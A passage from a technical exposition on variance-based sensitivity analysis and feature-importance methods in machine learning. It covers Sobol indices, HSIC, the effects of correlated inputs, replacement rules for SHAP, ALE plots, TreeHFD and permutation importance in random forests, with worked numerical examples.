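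For example, suppose the first row of A is (0, 1, −1) and the first row of B is (1, −1, 1). The first row of AB1 is then (1, 1, −1). The running example gives outputs of 0, −1 and 1 for these three points. The row contributes 1² / 2 = 0.5 to the average for the total index and −1 × (1 − 0) = −1 to the average for the first-order index. Over many rows the two averages approach 3 and 1, and dividing by 5 gives a total index of 0.6 and a first-order index of 0.2.

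*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) credits the squared-difference formula to a 1999 paper by Jansen, though Sobol' cites related formulas from 1982 and 1994. Sobol' compared the squared-difference formula with one that averages products of outputs. He found the product formula at least as precise for first-order indices and the squared-difference formula at least as precise for total indices.

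He also recommended subtracting an approximate mean from the output before multiplying. Otherwise, a large constant in the output can make the first-order estimates too noisy to use. In the running example, the average in step 6 for x1 estimates a quantity whose true value is 1, and with 10,000 rows its standard error is about 0.07. Adding 1,000 to the function raises the standard error to about 24, even though it changes none of the true indices.

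Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, estimated the indices for a small neural network that predicts diabetes from eight features. The estimates settled as they increased the sample from 128 to 65,536 points. Glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest. A network trained on those three and insulin was about 80 percent accurate, compared with 82.5 percent for all eight features. A network trained on the other four reached 69 percent, which is only slightly better than predicting that no one has diabetes, since that would be correct for about 65 percent of patients in the standard version of this data set.

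They call the method practically impossible for large image classifiers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so using 65,536 base points would take about 200 million predictions. At 10,000 predictions a second, this would take less than six hours, so their claim seems too strong for images this small. For larger images, the number of predictions is an obstacle unless the analyst groups the pixels.

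### Estimating the indices from existing samples

The two-matrix method requires control over the inputs. Analysts often have only a table of earlier runs, or a system whose inputs they can't set. They can still estimate first-order indices by sorting the runs into bins by the value of one input. The average variance of the output within the bins approximates the variance that remains once that input is known. Dividing this average by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives that input's index. The same runs can be re-sorted for every input, so the number of runs needn't grow with the number of inputs.

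Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, adapted this approach at Sandia National Laboratories for neural networks on analog chips. These chips store each network weight as an electrical conductance, with a slight error. Storing a weight more precisely takes more energy, so the aim was to find the weights for which precision matters most. The inputs were therefore the network's weights, not the features of the data. The algorithm processes runs in batches because all the runs together may not fit in a computer's memory.

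Earlier methods usually put the same number of runs in each bin, which Portone and colleagues found can bias the estimates. In one test with normally distributed inputs and 50 bins, the estimated index of an input that entered partly through its square was clearly too low even with 100,000 samples. The outermost bins are wide because few values fall in the tails, and the square changes quickly there. The method counts the variation inside those bins as variance not due to the input.

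For f = x² with a standard normal x, the true index is 1, but 50 bins with equal numbers of samples give an estimate of about 0.93, however many samples there are. Bins of equal width give more than 0.99 with 100,000 samples. Equal-width bins are not always better, because some may hold very few samples. More bins reduce the bias but increase the noise.

Noise is a serious problem when there are thousands of inputs. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the positive estimates of the first-order indices added up to 4.37, although the true indices add up to 0.35. A true index can't be negative, so Portone and colleagues use the negative estimates to gauge the noise and keep only estimates that exceed four times that level.

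They applied this to two networks:

- A network that detects events in satellite images has 10,696 weights. With 50,000 samples, 209 weights passed the threshold, and the ten largest indices added up to 0.52.
- An image classifier has 174,128 weights. With 750,000 samples, 1,205 weights passed, and their indices added up to 0.28.

For the satellite network, the 209 indices added up to 0.96, but a slightly lower threshold gave a sum of 1.14, which is impossible for true first-order indices. The ranking of the largest weights is therefore more trustworthy than the sums. For the classifier, Portone and colleagues expect interactions to account for much of the remaining variance, but the discarded weights could also account for much of it. If each discarded weight had an index of 0.000004, far below the cut-off of about 0.00005, together they would explain another 69 percent of the output's variance.

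The binning method suits machine learning, where the data usually exist already. However, it needs far more samples to estimate total indices, and when features depend on one another, the index for one feature also includes effects of the features that vary with it.

### Changing the input distribution

The indices depend on the input distribution as well as the function, so they can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the standard deviation of x3 in the running example doubles. The terms x3 and x1x2x3 then have variance 4 each, and the total variance is 11. The total indices of x1, x2 and x3 become 6/11, 6/11 and 8/11 (0.55, 0.55 and 0.73), so x3 moves from the lowest total index to the highest.

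Changing an input's mean can also change the indices. If x1 averages 1 and the standard deviations keep their original values, the total indices become 0.33, 0.78 and 0.33. x1 becomes less important and x2 more important, because x1 now multiplies x2 by 1 on average instead of 0. A bank that uses one credit model in two regions could likewise find that income has a large index in one and a small index in the other.

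To check whether the ranking of inputs depends on the assumed distribution, an analyst can repeat the analysis with several plausible distributions. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) proposes a check that needs no new model runs. The method finds the small change to the distribution that would alter an index most, then reweights the existing runs to imitate that change. If the ranking stays the same, the analyst can rely on it with more confidence.

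Hart and Gremaud tried this on the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs were clearly the most influential, but their order was uncertain. Another had a small index under every change they tried, so they could safely call it unimportant. In a second version, they gave that input a distribution with little probability near one end of its range, and all the indices appeared robust. They traced this to how their method had divided the input space, which allowed only tiny changes to the distribution. Indices may therefore appear robust only because the changes tested were too small.

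### Measures beyond variance

Variance describes how widely an output spreads around its average, but an input can affect the output in other ways. Suppose f = x1x2, where x2 is uniform between −1 and 1 and x1 is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average output is zero whether x1 is 1 or 3, so the first-order index of x1 is 0. But the output lies between −1 and 1 when x1 is 1, and between −3 and 3 when x1 is 3.

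Emanuele Borgonovo proposed a measure in 2007 that compares whole distributions:

δi = ½ × the average over xi of ∫ |p(y) − p(y | xi)| dy

Here p(y) is the probability density of the output, and p(y | xi) is its density once xi is known. The integral is the area between the two density curves. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 only if knowing xi leaves the output's distribution unchanged. In the example, p(y) is 1/3 between −1 and 1, and 1/12 between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. If x1 is 1, the density is 1/2 between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so the area between the curves is 2 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/12 = 2/3. The area is also 2/3 if x1 is 3, so δ1 is 1/3.

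The measure can still miss an interaction. If x1 is −1 or 1 instead, the output is uniform between −1 and 1 in both cases, so knowing x1 alone gives no information about the output, and δ1 is 0. Yet switching x1 from −1 to 1 reverses the sign of the output, whatever the value of x2, and the total index of x1 is 1.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, also looks beyond the average. It tests whether runs with similar values of an input tend to have similar outputs. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two values. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With k as the similarity of two runs' inputs and l as the similarity of their outputs,

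HSIC = E[k × l] + E[k] × E[l] − 2 × E[k̄ × l̄]

The first two averages are over pairs of independent runs. In the last average, k̄ is the average similarity between one run's input and the inputs of all the others, and l̄ is the same for its output. Suppose the input is a coin flip and the kernel is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. If the output equals the input, HSIC is 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. If the output is a separate coin flip, HSIC is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 0.

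With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero only if the input and output are independent. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (2022) warns that the width of the kernel matters in practice. All runs look alike if the kernel is far too wide, and all look different if it is far too narrow. Kernels can also compare outputs that are not single numbers. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (2013), for example, applies HSIC to two-dimensional maps.

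The raw value of HSIC has no natural scale. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) divides it by √(HSIC(input, input) × HSIC(output, output)), which gives 1 when the output equals the input. It also notes that standard HSIC doesn't split into single effects and interactions as variance does. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) develops kernel-based indices that add up to 1 for independent inputs and include the Sobol indices as a special case.

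Without such a construction, adding an input to a group can lower the group's HSIC, even though a larger group can't contain less information about the output. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) calls this a key barrier to interpretation and defines first-order and total HSIC indices meant to work for correlated inputs too.

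## When the inputs depend on one another

An analyst can often reasonably vary a simulator's inputs independently. In the flood model, the smoothness of the river bed has no bearing on how high someone builds the dyke, and the equation applies to any combination of the two. The inputs to a trained model, however, usually depend on one another. Heavier people tend to have larger waists, for example, so few of the health records used to train a model break this pattern. Simulators sometimes have dependent inputs too, as with the two blood pressures in the Pulse engine. Most of the matches between sensitivity indices and explanation methods described so far rely on independent inputs, and dependence is probably the most common reason they fail.

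### Indices that no longer add up

Suppose f = x1 + x2, where both inputs are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8. The output variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. For a given x1, the mean of x2 is 0.8x1, so the mean output is 1.8x1. The variance of 1.8x1 is 3.24, so the first-order index of x1 is 3.24 / 3.6 = 0.9. For the total index, the analyst fixes x2 instead. The variance left in x1 is then 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the total index of x1 is 0.36 / 3.6 = 0.1. x2 has the same indices. The first-order indices add up to 1.8 and the total indices to 0.2, so each input seems to explain nine times as much variance alone as it does in total.

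The calculations are correct, but the names "first-order" and "total" are now misleading. The first-order index for x1 includes everything x1 helps to predict, including much of the variation in x2. The total index includes only what x1 adds once x2 is known. If the correlation is −0.8, the two values swap, so the first-order index is 0.1 and the total index is 0.9. The function still has no interaction, so a total index above the first-order index no longer indicates one.

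*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses four indices for each input, a first-order and a total index that include the influence of correlations and another such pair that excludes it. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, both indices in the first pair are 0.9 and both in the second are 0.1. The equality within each pair correctly shows that there is no interaction. The usual first-order index includes correlations and the usual total index excludes them, so either can be larger. Shapley effects are another remedy, since they divide the overlap among the inputs and always add up to 1.

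Partial dependence and the first-order index also stop matching. Suppose a model predicts y = x1 and ignores x2, which has a correlation of 0.6 with x1. Setting x2 to a new value in every case doesn't change the predictions, so its partial dependence curve is flat. But x1 averages 0.6x2 among cases with a given x2, so x2 has a first-order index of 0.6² = 0.36. Bénesse and colleagues call this a "bouncing effect", because x2 is linked to the output only through another input. The effect matters for fairness because a lender may leave ethnicity out of a model whose predictions still correlate with ethnicity through applicants' postcodes.

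The two-matrix method can misestimate the total index in a similar way, because it replaces an input with an independent draw. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for dependent inputs, where the new value must come from the input's distribution given all the others. In the example f = x1 + x2, independent draws would give 1 / 3.6 = 0.28, while the total index is 0.1. The 0.28 is still informative, because this measure is zero only if the function ignores the input.

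### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

These discrepancies come from different ways of handling unknown features. To find out what x1 contributes, a method needs the model's prediction when only x1 is known, and most models don't accept blanks. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill them in:

- Baseline replacement sets the unknown features to fixed values, such as zero or their averages.
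- Marginal replacement draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the predictions.
- Conditional replacement draws them from their distribution given the known features, and averages the predictions.

Many papers call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational". Each rule leads to its own functional ANOVA decomposition, through the same steps of averaging and subtracting. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of zero, the terms are:

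| Replacement | Term for x1 | Term for x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | x1 | x2 | 0 |
| Marginal | x1 | x2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.8x1 | 1.8x2 | −0.8(x1 + x2) |

Conditional replacement produces an interaction term even though the function has none. This term corrects for the overlap, which both single-input terms include. The three conditional terms are also correlated, so their variances don't add up to the output's variance.

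Fumagalli and colleagues tested the three rules on four normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 between every pair. The target was 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 plus a little noise, so x4 had no effect on it. They fitted a linear model with the correct terms and explained its prediction for the case (1, 1, 1, 1), where the formula gives 8. The table gives exact values for conditional replacement, calculated from the formula. "Alone" is the change in the average prediction when one feature becomes known and the others stay unknown. "Last" is the change when it becomes known after all the others.

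| Correlation | x1 or x2, alone | x3, alone | x4, alone | x1 or x2, last | x3, last | x4, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature gets almost as much credit as the features the model uses when each is considered alone. It gets no credit when it is added last, but the relevant features also get very little when they are added last, because any three of the four features nearly determine the fourth.

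Baseline and marginal replacement give x4 zero throughout. Correlation still affects marginal replacement, however. The value for x3 alone rises from 2 to 2.9 as the correlation goes from 0 to 0.9, because x3 multiplies x1x2, whose average rises from 0 to 0.9.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement, mostly when computing SHAP values. Marginal replacement gives no credit to features that the model doesn't use, but it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Conditional replacement keeps the combinations realistic but gives credit to unused features.

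In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the application. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so marginal replacement gave it no credit. Conditional replacement gave it some credit and reduced the credit given to the other features. They consider conditional replacement useful for detecting whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although they note that simpler checks, such as correlations, can also reveal this.

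For loans they favour marginal replacement, because a rejected applicant wants to know how the bank's model works. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site and reset up to ten features of each applicant to the average, in order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking.

That result was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is reset to the average. The test confirms that marginal replacement describes the model, but it is weaker evidence that applicants could follow the advice, since someone who pays off a debt, for example, may change several features at once.

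For biological discovery, Chen and colleagues favour conditional replacement. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional replacement gave credit to the dropped genes too, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 than marginal replacement did. But marginal replacement also shared the credit among correlated genes when they used an elastic net, a similar regression that spreads weight over them, so a biologist can change the model instead of the explanation method.

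Later work mostly accepts that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement should depend on the purpose of the analysis. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal replacement by default and tests conditional replacement separately. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) considers conditional replacement the relevant choice for finding which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. It also notes that recent releases of common SHAP software default to marginal replacement, so many users probably never choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a Shapley value "underdetermined" unless the researcher states the replacement rule.

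Marginal replacement is also popular because it is easier to carry out. It only requires copying values from other rows of the data, whereas conditional replacement requires a model of how the features depend on one another. With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets of known features, each with its own conditional distribution. Analysts usually simplify the problem by assuming a normal distribution or training a generative model, and errors in the assumed distribution or generative model then affect the explanation.

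### The extrapolation argument

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes the best-known case against marginal replacement. The methods it criticizes include partial dependence, individual curves and shuffling a feature's values, which all combine a value of one feature with values of the other features from a different case. If two features are strongly dependent, this creates many cases that the training data almost never contain, such as a high value of one with a low value of the other. The model's predictions for these cases depend on how its training algorithm extrapolates. An average over these predictions therefore partly measures extrapolation, and can make a feature look important when it isn't.

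Marginal replacement can produce many unrealistic cases. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their values differ by more than 2 in fewer than one real case in 100,000. After marginal replacement of one feature, they differ by that much in about 16 percent of cases.

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases where the target was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1 where there was data, but on both features in the empty corners of the feature space. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average target of the training cases in each box. Every box must contain training cases, so a box that covers part of an empty corner also extends into the region with data, and the cases there may resemble a point in the corner in x2 instead of x1.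 Marginal replacement samples those corners heavily, so x2 appears to matter.

Neural networks extrapolate differently. Their predictions in the corners varied widely from one trained network to the next, which also inflated the apparent importance of x2.

In a test with ten features, the first five had the same true coefficient, but x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks both ranked x1 and x2 above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. Correlation alone doesn't cause this error. When the true relationship was linear, a linear regression ranked the features correctly at any correlation, because its extrapolations follow the true line.

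Defenders of marginal replacement can reply that the forest does respond to x2 in those corners, so a method that shows this describes the forest correctly. Whether this response matters depends on where the model will be used. A bank that plans to lend in a new country, where income and age may be related differently, needs to know how its model treats combinations that were rare at home. Someone testing a model for weaknesses may also want unusual inputs. But it is a mistake to average these responses with those for ordinary cases and present the result as a description of how the model treats its usual customers or how the world works.

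Individual curves allow a compromise. Hooker and Mentch draw each curve as a solid line over the range that is plausible for that case and as a broken line elsewhere, so the reader can see both what the model does and where the data support it. Deciding what is plausible again requires an estimate of the conditional distribution.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a replacement for partial dependence that stays close to the data. They first considered the M plot, which shows the average prediction among cases with a given value of the feature. It avoids extrapolation but mixes in the effects of correlated features. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.8, the M plot for x1 has a slope of 1.8 instead of 1. This is the same bias as in a regression that omits a relevant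 variable.

Their solution was to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

1. Divide the range of the feature into short intervals.
2. For each real case in an interval, set the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, leave the other features alone, and subtract the two predictions.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

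The result is an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve. Subtracting two predictions for the same case removes whatever the other features contribute by themselves. The curve for x1 in the example therefore has the correct slope of 1, and a feature that the model ignores gets a flat line. ALE also needs fewer predictions than partial dependence. With 1,000 cases and 50 points on the curve, it takes 2,000 instead of 50,000. Palar and colleagues recommend partial dependence for independent inputs and ALE for strongly correlated ones.

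Borgonovo and colleagues point out that even ALE extrapolates a little, since the ends of an interval are not real cases. But no case moves further than the width of its interval, so the problem is much smaller. Narrower intervals reduce it further but make the averages noisier.

Interactions cause a more serious difficulty. For f = x1x2 with a correlation of 0.8, the ALE curve for x1 is 0.4(x1² − 1), which rises by 1.6 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. The same change in x1 raises the prediction by 2 for a case with x2 = 1 and lowers it by 2 for a case with x2 = −1. The curve adds up local effects from different groups of cases, so it doesn't show how the prediction for a single case changes when x1 changes by a large amount.

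### A decomposition for dependent inputs

ALE gives a curve for each feature, but analysts may also want to split the whole function into single effects and interactions, as Hoeffding's decomposition does for independent inputs. Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) showed how to do this for dependent inputs by relaxing the requirement that all terms be uncorrelated. Their condition, hierarchical orthogonality, requires each term to be uncorrelated only with functions of a smaller set of its own inputs. For example, the interaction f12 must average to zero among cases with the same x1 and among cases with the same x2, but f1 and f2 may be correlated with each other.

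For f = x1 + x2, the terms x1 and x2 satisfy the condition at any correlation, with no interaction term. When f = x1x2 and the correlation is 0.8, x2 usually has the same sign as x1, so the product tends to be large when x1 is far from zero in either direction. Its average given x1 is 0.8x1². The interaction term can't contain the part predictable from x1 or x2 alone, so the decomposition moves that part into single-input terms of about 0.49(x1² − 1) and 0.49(x2² − 1).

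This table compares the resulting terms with the three kinds of curve, each shifted to average zero, for a correlation of 0.8:

| Method | x1 in f = x1 + x2 | x2 in f = x1 | x1 in f = x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x1 | 0 | 0 |
| M plot | 1.8x1 | 0.8x2 | 0.8(x1² − 1) |
| ALE | x1 | 0 | 0.4(x1² − 1) |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | x1 | 0 | 0.49(x1² − 1) |

All the methods except the M plot agree when there is no interaction. The hierarchical decomposition gives no credit to an unused feature and depends only on the function's values where data can occur, so it avoids the main objection to each side of the replacement dispute. However, the variances of its terms still don't sum to the total variance. For f = x1 + x2, each term has a variance of 1, but the total is 3.6. The remaining 1.6 comes from the covariance between the terms and can't be attributed to either input alone.

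The decomposition is unique only under certain conditions. Stone and Hooker assumed that the inputs fill a box and that their density stays between two positive constants. Chastaing and colleagues weakened this assumption in 2012. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) states the weaker condition, which is that the density at each point must be at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if any group of inputs were independent of the rest. This condition allows strong dependence but rules out distributions in which some combination of values never occurs even though its separate parts do. It is sufficient but not necessary. Correlated normal inputs violate it in the far corners, yet the terms in the table satisfy hierarchical orthogonality exactly.

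### TreeHFD

For a long time the decomposition had little practical use, because calculating it required knowing the full distribution of the inputs. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates it from a data sample for models that add up or average many decision trees.

A tree's predictions change only at its split values, so TreeHFD uses these values to divide the feature space into a grid for each tree. It gives every term of the decomposition one unknown constant per grid cell, then finds the constants by least squares. The constants should add up to the tree's predictions at the data points, and each interaction should average to zero along every row and column of the grid. Summing each term over the trees gives the terms for the whole model.

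By default, TreeHFD includes interactions between at most two features. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of cases. For models with many features, the time also grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so the method works best with shallow trees. Bénard proves that the estimates converge to the right terms for the trees as the sample grows, if the density is bounded as Stone and Hooker assumed and the analyst doesn't limit the order of interactions.

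The first test used six normally distributed features with pairwise correlations of 0.5, and the target was sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4 plus noise. Bénard trained 100 boosted trees on 5,000 cases and compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP software for trees, extended to interactions. The mean squared error for the interaction of x1 and x2 was 0.04 with TreeHFD and 0.35 with TreeSHAP. The true interaction term has a variance of 0.45, so the TreeSHAP estimate was nearly as far off as a guess of zero everywhere. TreeHFD did much worse on a random forest, with an error of 0.29 for the interaction of x3 and x4, which has the same variance.

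The comparison is a little unfair because TreeSHAP isn't designed to produce this decomposition. But its results were closer to the hierarchical terms than to the marginal ones for every relevant component except the single effect of x2. This suggests that TreeSHAP users may have been getting something close to the hierarchical decomposition, with a lot of noise.

On nine real data sets, the TreeHFD terms reproduced the models' predictions with an error of no more than 3 percent of the variance. The strongest correlation between an interaction and one of its single effects was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD, compared with 0.13 to 0.9 for TreeSHAP. Because TreeHFD minimises these correlations by design, the low values matter less than its ability to achieve them and still match the predictions. For California house prices, its curve for longitude had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which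 TreeSHAP hardly detected.

### An exact result for categories

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an explicit formula for the decomposition when features take a limited number of values. The formula works for any kind of model and extends their earlier result for yes-or-no features. They build each term from simple functions whose value is 1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the combination of feature values. Averaging such a function over the data cancels the probabilities and leaves a sum of plus and minus ones, which is zero. This makes the terms hierarchically orthogonal, and they then find the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations.

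For example, suppose two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, are coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each is "yes" half the time, and they agree in 80 percent of cases. The model predicts 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Its interaction term is 0.1 where the features agree and −0.4 where they disagree. Among cases with the same x1, the term averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. Subtracting it from the prediction leaves −0.1 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, a constant plus a separate effect for each feature. If the features were independent, the interaction term would be 0.25 where they agree and −0.25 where they disagree.

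The decomposition is unique if every combination of values can occur. Ferrere and colleagues computed it in full for a data set with 1,728 combinations in half a second, and for one with 12,960 in 54 seconds. Larger data sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the method adds terms one at a time, starting with single effects, and keeps those that the earlier terms can't reproduce.

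How well a short list of terms approximates a model's predictions depends on the model. For a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms, single effects reproduced the predictions almost perfectly. For a model that classifies poker hands, single effects explained only 0.3 percent of the variance, which makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how the cards combine. For a network that reads black-and-white handwritten digits, single effects explained 54 percent of the variance, and 10,000 terms explained 86 percent after 15 minutes of computing.

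When some combinations of input values are missing, several decompositions fit the data equally well. In one test, the function was the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5x3, and x3 was an exact copy of x2. The method gave x3 no credit because x2 came first in the list and x3 added nothing new. With the columns in the opposite order, x3 would have received the credit. Marginal replacement would distinguish x2 from x3, since the formula treats them differently, but only by evaluating the model on cases where the two values differ.

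## Permuting or removing a feature

Variance-based indices describe how much a model's predictions vary, whether or not they are accurate. Machine learning practitioners more often want to know how much worse a model would predict without a given feature. They can permute the feature's values and run the same model again, or remove the feature and train a new model. Under the right conditions, both procedures measure the total index, although permuting gives twice its value.

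### Three measures of importance

Permutation importance comes from Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, but it works for any model:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on a set of cases, preferably ones that played no part in its training.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases, and leave the other features and the target in place.
3. Run the model on the shuffled cases and calculate the average loss again.
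4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.

Shuffling is a form of marginal replacement. Conditional permutation importance, which Carolin Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead replaces each value with one that is consistent with the case's other features. In leave-one-covariate-out ("covariate" is a statistical term for a feature), the analyst trains a second model without the feature and subtracts the first model's loss from the second's. With 20 features, this requires training 20 extra models, while permutation importance requires none.

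### Why permutation importance is twice the total effect

Suppose the target is y = f(x) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the features. Suppose also that the features are independent, the model has learned f exactly, and the loss is squared error.

1. Before shuffling, the model's only error is the noise, so its average loss is the variance of the noise.
2. Shuffling feature i turns each case x into a case x′ with a new value of that feature. The error becomes noise + f(x) − f(x′).
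3. Squaring this gives the squared noise, the squared change in the prediction and a cross term. The cross term averages zero, so the loss rises by the average of (f(x) − f(x′))².
4. The cases x and x′ share all their other features and have two independent values of feature i. As in the two-matrix method for total indices, the average squared difference, and so the rise in loss, is twice the variance that remains when every other feature is known.

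That remaining variance is the total effect, or the total index multiplied by the output's variance.

In the running example, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, replacing x1 with x1′ changes the output by (x1′ − x1)(1 + x2 + x2x3). The squares of the two factors average 2 and 3, so the permutation importance of x1 is 2 × 3 = 6. The importance of x2 is also 6, and that of x3 is 4. Dividing these by twice the output variance, which is 10, gives the total indices of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

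Leave-one-covariate-out gives 3, 3 and 2. Without x1, the best possible prediction is x2 + x3, which omits three terms of variance 1 each. Permutation importance is twice as large because the model still uses the shuffled value. Its predictions lose the variation that the true value would have explained and gain irrelevant variation from the shuffled one.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, credit a 2015 doctoral thesis by Baptiste Gregorutti with first linking permutation importance to the total index. They think the link took so long to find because sensitivity analysis until recently focused on independent inputs, which are rare in machine learning.

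The conditions hold exactly in some unusual settings. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) measures the importance of decisions in a data analysis, such as whether to exclude outliers. The inputs are the decisions, and the output is the analysis result. If a surrogate model reproduces the result for every combination of decisions, its permutation importance reduces to scores that match Sobol indices. The decisions are also independent by construction when each combination occurs once.

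### Three versions for random forests

Bénard and colleagues asked what permutation importance measures when features depend on one another. They studied random forests, whose users often call this measure "mean decrease accuracy" (MDA). They found three different definitions of MDA in the code of four popular packages, each of which had roughly half a million users in 2020.

The definitions differ partly in which cases they use. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the cases, and the rest are its out-of-bag cases.

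- The train-test version, which scikit-learn uses, shuffles a feature in a separate test set and measures the error of the whole forest.
- The Breiman-Cutler version, in the packages ranger and randomForestSRC, measures each tree's error on its own out-of-bag cases and then averages over the trees.
- The Ishwaran-Kogalur version, also in randomForestSRC, gives each tree its own shuffle. For each case, it averages the predictions of the trees that didn't train on it, and then measures the error of that average.

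The randomForest package uses the Breiman-Cutler version but divides the result by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues find this questionable, because the standard deviation for an irrelevant feature is close to zero, so dividing by it can produce a high score.

They then proved what each version converges to as the number of cases grows. The limits combine up to three quantities:

- The total effect shrinks as a feature becomes easier to predict from the others.
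- The marginal total effect is the total effect that the feature would have if it were independent of the others, so it can stay high when the feature is redundant.
- The remaining quantity has no standard name, but "shift" describes it well. For a case with given values of the other features, shuffling changes the average prediction, and the shift term is the average square of that change. It is zero for independent features.

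The train-test and Breiman-Cutler versions converge to the sum of all three. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version converges to the total effect plus the shift. It lacks the marginal total effect because each tree receives a different false value, and averaging over many trees cancels the variation these values cause.

The table gives the limits for x1 in two simple functions of standard normal features.

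| Function | Correlation | Total effect | Marginal total effect | Shift | Train-test and Breiman-Cutler | Ishwaran-Kogalur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 2 | 1 |
| x1x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| x1x2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.92 | 3.28 | 2.28 |

For independent features, two packages can therefore report scores that differ by a factor of two and still agree about every feature. For x1 + x2, or any other function without interactions, correlation doesn't affect either score, because the shift rises by exactly as much as the total effect falls. For x1x2, correlation raises the permutation importance from 2 to 3.28, although a model without x1 would lose only about a third as much as it would if the features were independent. For this product, the shift exceeds the other two terms combined once the correlation is above about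 0.71.

Whether this is a fault depends partly on the purpose. Bénard and colleagues distinguish between finding a small set of features that predicts well and finding every influential feature so that experts can study them. If two strongly correlated features both matter, an analyst would drop one for the first purpose and keep both for the second. The total effect suits the first purpose. The marginal total effect is reasonable for the second, which makes permutation importance reasonable for it too if there are no interactions, but the shift term is not useful for either purpose.

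The proof assumes that the features fill a box without empty regions and that the trees become accurate everywhere in it. With enough data, such a forest predicts even the shuffled cases correctly. A forest trained on a few thousand cases usually has to extrapolate, which adds an error that the limits don't include.

### The Sobol-MDA

Bénard and colleagues designed a replacement, the Sobol-MDA, that estimates the total index without shuffling or retraining. It removes a feature from a forest by ignoring every split that uses it:

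1. Send a case down a tree. At a split on the unwanted feature, follow both branches.
2. The case may now end up in several leaves. Find the training cases that end up in the same set of leaves.
3. Use the average target of those training cases as the tree's new prediction.
4. Average these predictions over the trees for which the case is out-of-bag. Subtract the forest's original squared error from the new one, and divide by the variance of the target.

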